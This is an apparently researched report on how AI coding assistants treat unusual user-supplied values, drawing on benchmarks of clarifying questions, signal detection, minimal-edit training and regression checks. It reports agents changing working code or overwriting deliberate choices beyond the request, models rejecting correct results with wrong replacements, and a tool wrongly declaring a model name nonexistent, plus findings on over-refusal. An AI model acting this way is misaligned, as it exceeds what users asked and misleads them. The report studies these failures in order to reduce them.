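When told only that it could ask questions, GPT-5.5 raised 15% of the necessary questions, and 59% of the questions it asked were necessary. With CONTRA, it raised 37% of the necessary questions, but only 50% of those it asked were necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on both measures, raising 44% of the necessary questions instead of 32%, while the share of its questions that were necessary rose from 45% to 59%. The filter would help an assistant skip questions about values that make no difference, but it would help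 little with a port number, because programs that use 5432 and 5433 behave differently whether or not the user made a mistake.

Agents that ask better questions also tend to produce better software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Agents questioned a simulated client before writing any code, then worked without further help. Across nine models, scores for understanding the client's requirements correlated strongly with the share of projects that passed every test (r = 0.89). Stronger models may be better at both, so this doesn't prove that better questions caused the better results. GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures but still failed 33 of the 100 projects.

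These experiments mostly test missing information, whereas an unusual port is information the user has supplied. The closest cases are the contradictory instructions that make up 22% of the gaps in HiL-Bench. An agent might notice a strange value more easily than a missing one, since the strange value appears in the request. It might also be less likely to question a value the user has stated explicitly.

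The simulated users in these tests also never get tired of answering. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to account for this in customer-service tasks. They gave every question a cost based on a readability score *r* out of 20 and a value score *v* out of 10:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

A clear, necessary question with scores of 18 and 9 has an effort rating of 1.2, while a confusing, avoidable one with scores of 8 and 1 has a rating of 2.5. When human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions, their choice of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

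Limiting eight models to between one and three questions reduced the total cost by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. Many of their questions had evidently added little. But the limits also made the models fail some tasks they would otherwise have completed, so a fixed limit would be a poor choice where missing a mistake could do serious harm.

In everyday use, agents seem to ask too few questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. Some of those objections concerned ordinary bugs that no question would have prevented, and developers who share their sessions may not be typical. Still, most of these users could probably tolerate a few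 more questions.

### How to word a flag

A good flag lets the user decide without investigating. It names the value and the usual alternative, explains what will happen if the value is wrong, and states what the assistant has done. For example:

> The script connects to port 5433, as you asked. PostgreSQL normally uses 5432, so if 5433 is a typo, the script may fail or reach a different database. You can change the port at the top of `config.py`.

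A user with two clusters can dismiss this in a few seconds, and one who made a slip knows what to fix and where. Here is a poor flag for the same port:

> Some of your settings may be non-standard. Please review your configuration carefully before use.

The flag would be true of almost any project, and the user would have to check every setting to find the one it refers to. It also doesn't make clear whether the assistant has changed anything.

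Van der Sijs and colleagues collected similar requirements for drug alerts. An alert should be short enough to assess at a glance, make clear how serious the problem is, give a reason and suggest an alternative. Git's prompt does most of this in two lines. According to the tutorial *Git* (2022), it shows a warning that the user called a command named "comit", "which does not exist", followed by the question "Run 'commit' instead [y/N]?" The capital N means that pressing Enter without typing anything declines the correction.

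A flag should be no more certain than the evidence. BugBot reported that "Claude 4" did not exist, but its only evidence was that the name was unfamiliar. It should have said that the model might be newer than BugBot's training data and suggested checking the name against Anthropic's current list.

If several unusual values have the same explanation, one flag can cover them all. For example, if a project adds 1 to every standard port number, the assistant only needs to ask once about the pattern, rather than about each port.

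Repeating a flag that the user has already answered is especially wasteful. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that clinicians accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. If they accepted one in ten alerts about new drugs, they would accept only about one in 300 for drugs the patient had already taken. Zhang and colleagues had their customer-service agents check each new question against a record of the user's earlier answers, which reduced the burden of the agents' questions by a further 13% with little effect on their task scores.

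For a port, the assistant can keep that record in a code comment, such as "5433 is intentional: the old cluster uses 5432", so that another assistant or a colleague will see the reason next to the number. If the connection to 5433 later fails, the assistant should raise the port again, because the user answered before anyone knew about the failure.

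## How can wrong corrections be measured and reduced?

An assistant that copied every value exactly as written would get a perfect score on a test containing only deliberate deviations. A test containing only mistakes wouldn't penalize an assistant for overwriting deliberate choices. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) measures how often models report a faulty premise in a programming problem, counting only the problems that have one. A model that also reported faulty premises in sound problems would get the same score.

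Some newer tests include both correct and incorrect items. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on checking calculations from medical physics, such as the machine setting that delivers a prescribed dose of radiation. Half of the calculations were correct, and half contained one planted error. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly rejected at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the planted errors were large, but the low rate of false alarms shows that these models did not simply reject everything.

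Jin and Chen (2026) came closer to the test needed here in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They paired each of more than 700 programming tasks with a correct program and a faulty one, then asked five models whether each program met the task's requirements. But the faulty program is wrong whoever wrote it, while port 5433 can be right for one user and wrong for another. Nobody appears to have published a test that uses the same unusual value both as a deliberate choice and as a slip, so the following design is a proposal.

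### A paired test

Suppose an assistant receives a project's files and a request for code that connects to the orders database on port 5433. In one version of the project, the orders database runs on 5433 and an old billing database runs on 5432. In the other, the orders database runs on 5432 and nothing uses 5433. The request is identical in both cases, so the assistant can tell them apart only by reading the files.

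Adding requests for port 5432 gives four combinations:

| Port in the request | Orders database on 5433 | Orders database on 5432 |
|---|---|---|
| 5433 | Deliberate deviation | Slip |
| 5432 | Slip | Ordinary request |

An assistant that always writes 5432 gets two of the four right, and so does one that copies whatever it receives. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same structure to test whether models act at the right times. One set of four questions was about using a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a room that was either very dry or dangerously wet. All four required the same knowledge of the two devices, and for each device, only the state of the room changed the answer.

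People must also be able to tell from the files what the user intended. Someone who asks for port 5433 in the second project might be about to move the database to that port. Several people should label each item independently, and the researchers should drop any item the labelers disagree on.

Some of the clues could come from the writer instead of the project. For example, a test could present the same request once in a careful message and once in a message full of typing errors. The values should also range from well-known settings to obscure ones. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (2023) found that older models raised more false alarms about popular settings, and attributed this to the public web pages in the training data.

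### Counting each error separately

The table compares four imaginary assistants on 100 deliberate deviations and 100 slips. A flag is any reply that names the odd value. A vague warning about the settings doesn't count. *Mis-prompt* (2025) makes a similar distinction by scoring separately whether a response tries to identify an error and whether it identifies the right one.

| Assistant | False corrections | Needless flags | Missed slips | Flagged slips |
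|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always restores the usual value | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reads the context | 5 | 15 | 10 | 70 |

The assistant that reads the context leaves the other 80 deliberate values alone and silently fixes the other 20 slips. A single accuracy score would be 50% both for an assistant that copies everything and for one that always restores the usual value, although the first leaves every slip in place and the second overwrites every deliberate choice.

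Using the time losses from the port example, the context reader wastes about 610 minutes of the users' time on these 200 items, and the copier wastes 2,000. But half of the items are slips, a far higher share than in ordinary use. In the earlier example, 3,000 people typed 5433 on purpose and 90 by accident. At the same error rates, the context reader would make 150 false corrections and waste about 9,500 minutes, while the copier would waste 1,800. The context reader would do better than the copier only if its rate of silent false corrections fell from 5% to about 0.7%.

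A test with 100 deliberate items is too small to confirm a false-correction rate below 0.7%. An assistant that made no false corrections in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. It would take more than 400 attempts without a false correction to be reasonably sure that the rate was that low.

Nusrat made a similar adjustment for medical physics, where errors are rare. If only 1% of calculations were wrong and the models saw only a colleague's final result, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker models would point to a real error. The false alarms could also do harm. In these checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 16 correct results and replaced each with a wrong number.

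### Sensitivity and bias

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons for these errors. *Sensitivity* is how well the assistant distinguishes slips from deliberate choices. *Bias* is how readily it treats a value as a slip in the first place. Let H be the share of slips that the assistant flags or corrects, and F the share of deliberate values that it flags or corrects. Then

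sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. For the context reader, H is 90% and F is 20%, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is about −0.2. A negative c means the assistant leans towards seeing slips.

A new instruction might change only c. The next table uses illustrative figures to compare the effect of that change on the context reader with a real improvement.

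| Change | Slips caught | Deliberate values questioned | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| "Watch for typing errors" | 97% | 40% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| "Use every value as written" | 68% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Better reading of the context | 97% | 5% | 3.5 | −0.1 |

The instruction "Watch for typing errors" would score well on a test containing only slips, and "Use every value as written" would score well on one containing only deliberate values. Dong and colleagues report that on a test of when to call an outside tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (65% and 64%) but tended to make opposite errors. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most items, including many that didn't need it.

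### Prompts that trade one error for the other

Prompts often change bias more than sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested this with refusals of unsafe requests. All 13 models refused more readily when prompts stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, and average bias (c) fell from 0.55 to 0.30. At a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. The three commercial models responded to only 28 to 30 requests per condition, so the evidence comes mostly from the ten open-weight models.

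Telling a model how common something is has a similar effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. Changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. In five of the six model families, models gave this information too little weight before post-training and too much after it. Telling an assistant that most odd values are deliberate could therefore make it comply silently too often.

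Jin and Chen found a large shift when they asked models for more than a verdict. These are GPT-4o's results on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks:

| The model had to give | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| A verdict | 26% | 2% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 59% | 0% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73% | 0% |

With a small adjustment for the zeros, these rates give a d′ of about 2.6, 2.5 and 2.1. Asking for an explanation and a fix made GPT-4o much more critical without making it better at telling good programs from bad ones. The shift was smaller in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 36% when it also had to explain and fix them. In 14% of all wrong rejections that came with an explanation, the model had invented a requirement.

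Coding agents show the same trade-off. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Depending on the model, the agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change in 60.5% of cases, and in 88.5% when told to reproduce the bug first and leave the code alone if nothing was wrong. But when the code was only partly fixed, the same instruction raised the rate at which the model wrongly made no change from 77.3% to 93.6%. With or without the instruction, it left partly fixed code alone more often than fully fixed code. The instruction evidently made the model more reluctant to edit without making it better at recognizing when an edit was necessary.

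Changing the bias can't correct an assistant's mistaken belief. Nusrat examined one error in detail, the omission of a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted this distance correction in all 20 of its own calculations. As a checker, it accepted all 20 results that omitted the correction and rejected 19 of the 20 that included it. Making the model more cautious about objecting would reduce its false corrections, but it would still miss the real errors.

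### Asking the model to preserve the original

One simple request seems to reduce errors overall, not just trade one kind for another. In their bug-fixing experiment, Zhu and colleagues added the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the prompt. They had planted small bugs, for example by turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one or replacing `max` with `min`, and kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. In half of the tasks, changing a single token could repair the function.

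The clause reduced unneeded changes in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the share of successful repairs rose in 40 of them. If the clause had only made the models edit less, they would have left more bugs in place. By comparison, telling a reasoning model that a problem contained no typos recovered only a small part of its lost accuracy.

Among 530 repairs in the study that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary, 64% added defensive checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. Changes to outputs or side effects come closest to overwriting a user's choice, and the tests did not catch them.

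*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* also found that adding a single sentence raised the share of choices that matched the existing code, rather than the outdated guidelines, from about 4% to 91%. With that sentence, Codex CLI no longer rewrote any working code. But the experiment covered only outdated guidelines. If a team had just changed its guidelines and wanted the code updated to match, an agent that always followed the existing code would preserve the code the team wanted to replace.

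### Rewarding smaller edits

Training can teach a model to make only necessary changes, but the wrong reward can teach it to make unnecessary ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many repairs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for correct repairs with one that also favoured small edits, using code in Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The table shows the percentage of repairs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that were correct, and the percentage that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair.

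| Reward | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training | 86.3 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| Correctness only | 89.8 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 |
| Correctness and small edits | 91.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model better at fixing bugs but much worse at leaving the rest of the code intact. A mild penalty for larger repairs was enough to improve the reward. In the Python version, a correct repair earned 1 point, minus at most 0.05 if it was larger than the model's other correct attempts. The penalty applied only to problems that the model solved in at least 80% of its attempts, so the model had little reason to avoid edits before it had learned to fix the bug.

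Prompting models to make minimal changes gave mixed results in the same study. On Verilog, it raised the share of GPT-4's repairs that were both correct and small from 2% to 22%, but lowered the overall share that were correct from 70% to 56%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures.

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of minimal repairs. After fine-tuning, a small Qwen3 model repaired 93% of functions with familiar kinds of damage but only 46% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding test dropped from 32.6% to 17.7%. With reinforcement learning instead, it repaired 80% of functions with familiar damage and 78% of those with new damage, and its general score rose slightly to 33.2%. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to reverse particular kinds of damage, while reinforcement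 learning taught it a more general preference for small edits. This preference carried over to real bugs in Java, where unneeded changes fell by almost half, although the model could fix only 7% of those bugs.

These results suggest one reason commercial assistants edit too much. If a developer rewards a model only for passing tests, nothing in training discourages it from changing other things. How much this explains any particular product's behavior is unknown.

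Both training methods used functions that really were broken. A model trained this way may leave port 5433 alone while fixing something else, but it gets no practice at judging whether 5433 itself is a mistake. The training set would need pairs like those in the proposed test to provide that practice. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) shows the danger of using only one kind of example. Models trained only to resist bad arguments lost the ability to accept good ones, and models trained only to accept arguments became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

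### Recording a choice as a check

An assistant that respects a choice today may overwrite it next month, when the conversation is gone. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) proposes recording each choice as a *decision pin*, made up of the open question, an input for which the possible answers lead to different results, and the result the user chose. For example, if a request for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere doesn't mention negative radii, one reasonable program reports an error for a radius of −2 and another returns −33.51. The user picks one of these results, and the pin stores it. A radius of 3.5 would make a useless pin because both programs return the same volume.

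Before accepting a pin, the system writes two trial programs that should differ only on the open question, and runs them to confirm that they give different results on the input. On 40 small tasks, the resulting pins captured the intended question in 85% of cases with one model and 90% with another. Of 600 ordinary test suites that models wrote for the same tasks, 43% contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

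Pins worked as instructions but had no special advantage. When the prompt included a pin, the models produced the chosen result for the pinned input in all 210 attempts. On other inputs, a written rule did as well as a pin if it clearly stated which cases it covered.

The advantage of a pin is that a program can run it. In one test, a written rule required the models to preserve the type of number the user supplied, so a function had to accept 3.5 and return 29.75. When Mitsui added eleven more rules, both models began to reject 3.5 because a vague rule required an error for "invalid input", and the models applied it to decimals. Neither model found the conflict in five attempts at comparing the rules, but running the recorded example exposed it immediately.

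A pin for the port could be a short test that loads the project's settings and fails unless the orders database uses port 5433. The test would catch a silent correction, whatever caused it. But it would also protect a port number the user had entered by mistake, so the system should create the pin only after the user has seen what each port connects to.

*ContextCov* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole projects by turning written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks. It does this partly because agents sometimes follow common patterns in the surrounding code instead of the documented rules.

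### Practical steps

Nobody has tested most of the following steps on deliberate deviations specifically, so the case for them rests largely on reasoning from related results.

Users can say that a value is deliberate and explain why. Some indirect evidence suggests that giving reasons helps. In Nusrat's tests, gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected 5.3% of correct calculations when it saw a colleague's full working, compared with 38.7% when it saw only the final result. But working can also make a wrong value look convincing. GPT-6 Luna accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left out the distance correction, although it had included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Users editing existing code can also ask the assistant to keep as much of the original as possible. Of the steps described here, this one has the best direct evidence.

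Builders can give the assistant today's date and current documentation. The date would at least give a model like the one behind BugBot a sign that its training data might be outdated. The evidence is stronger for documentation, which greatly increased the use of new library functions in the experiments on software updates.

An assistant that doubts a model name can check it against the provider's live service before objecting. If the name exists, the assistant should not report it as invalid, even if it looks unfamiliar. The lookup can't confirm that the user meant that name, though, because a mistake can produce another valid name.

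Finally, builders can compare the literal values before and after an edit. A small program would list the numbers, names and quoted text in the user's request and the original files, then search for them in the result. For the port, its report might read:

```
config.py: port 5433 -> 5432 (change not requested)
```

This check doesn't depend on the model detecting its own changes, so it could catch undetected substitutions and copying faults as well as deliberate replacements. It should be more reliable than asking the model to review its own edits, which found only about a third of the unneeded code in the study of whole projects. It would also have many errors to catch, since coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) altered surrounding code that they should have preserved in up to 21.5% of cases.

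The program should report every changed value but block an edit only when the user has marked the value as deliberate, because some values are wrong and need to be changed. Of the 568 bugs that Zhu and colleagues planted, 11% were altered numbers, and a ban on changing numbers would have made those bugs impossible to fix properly.
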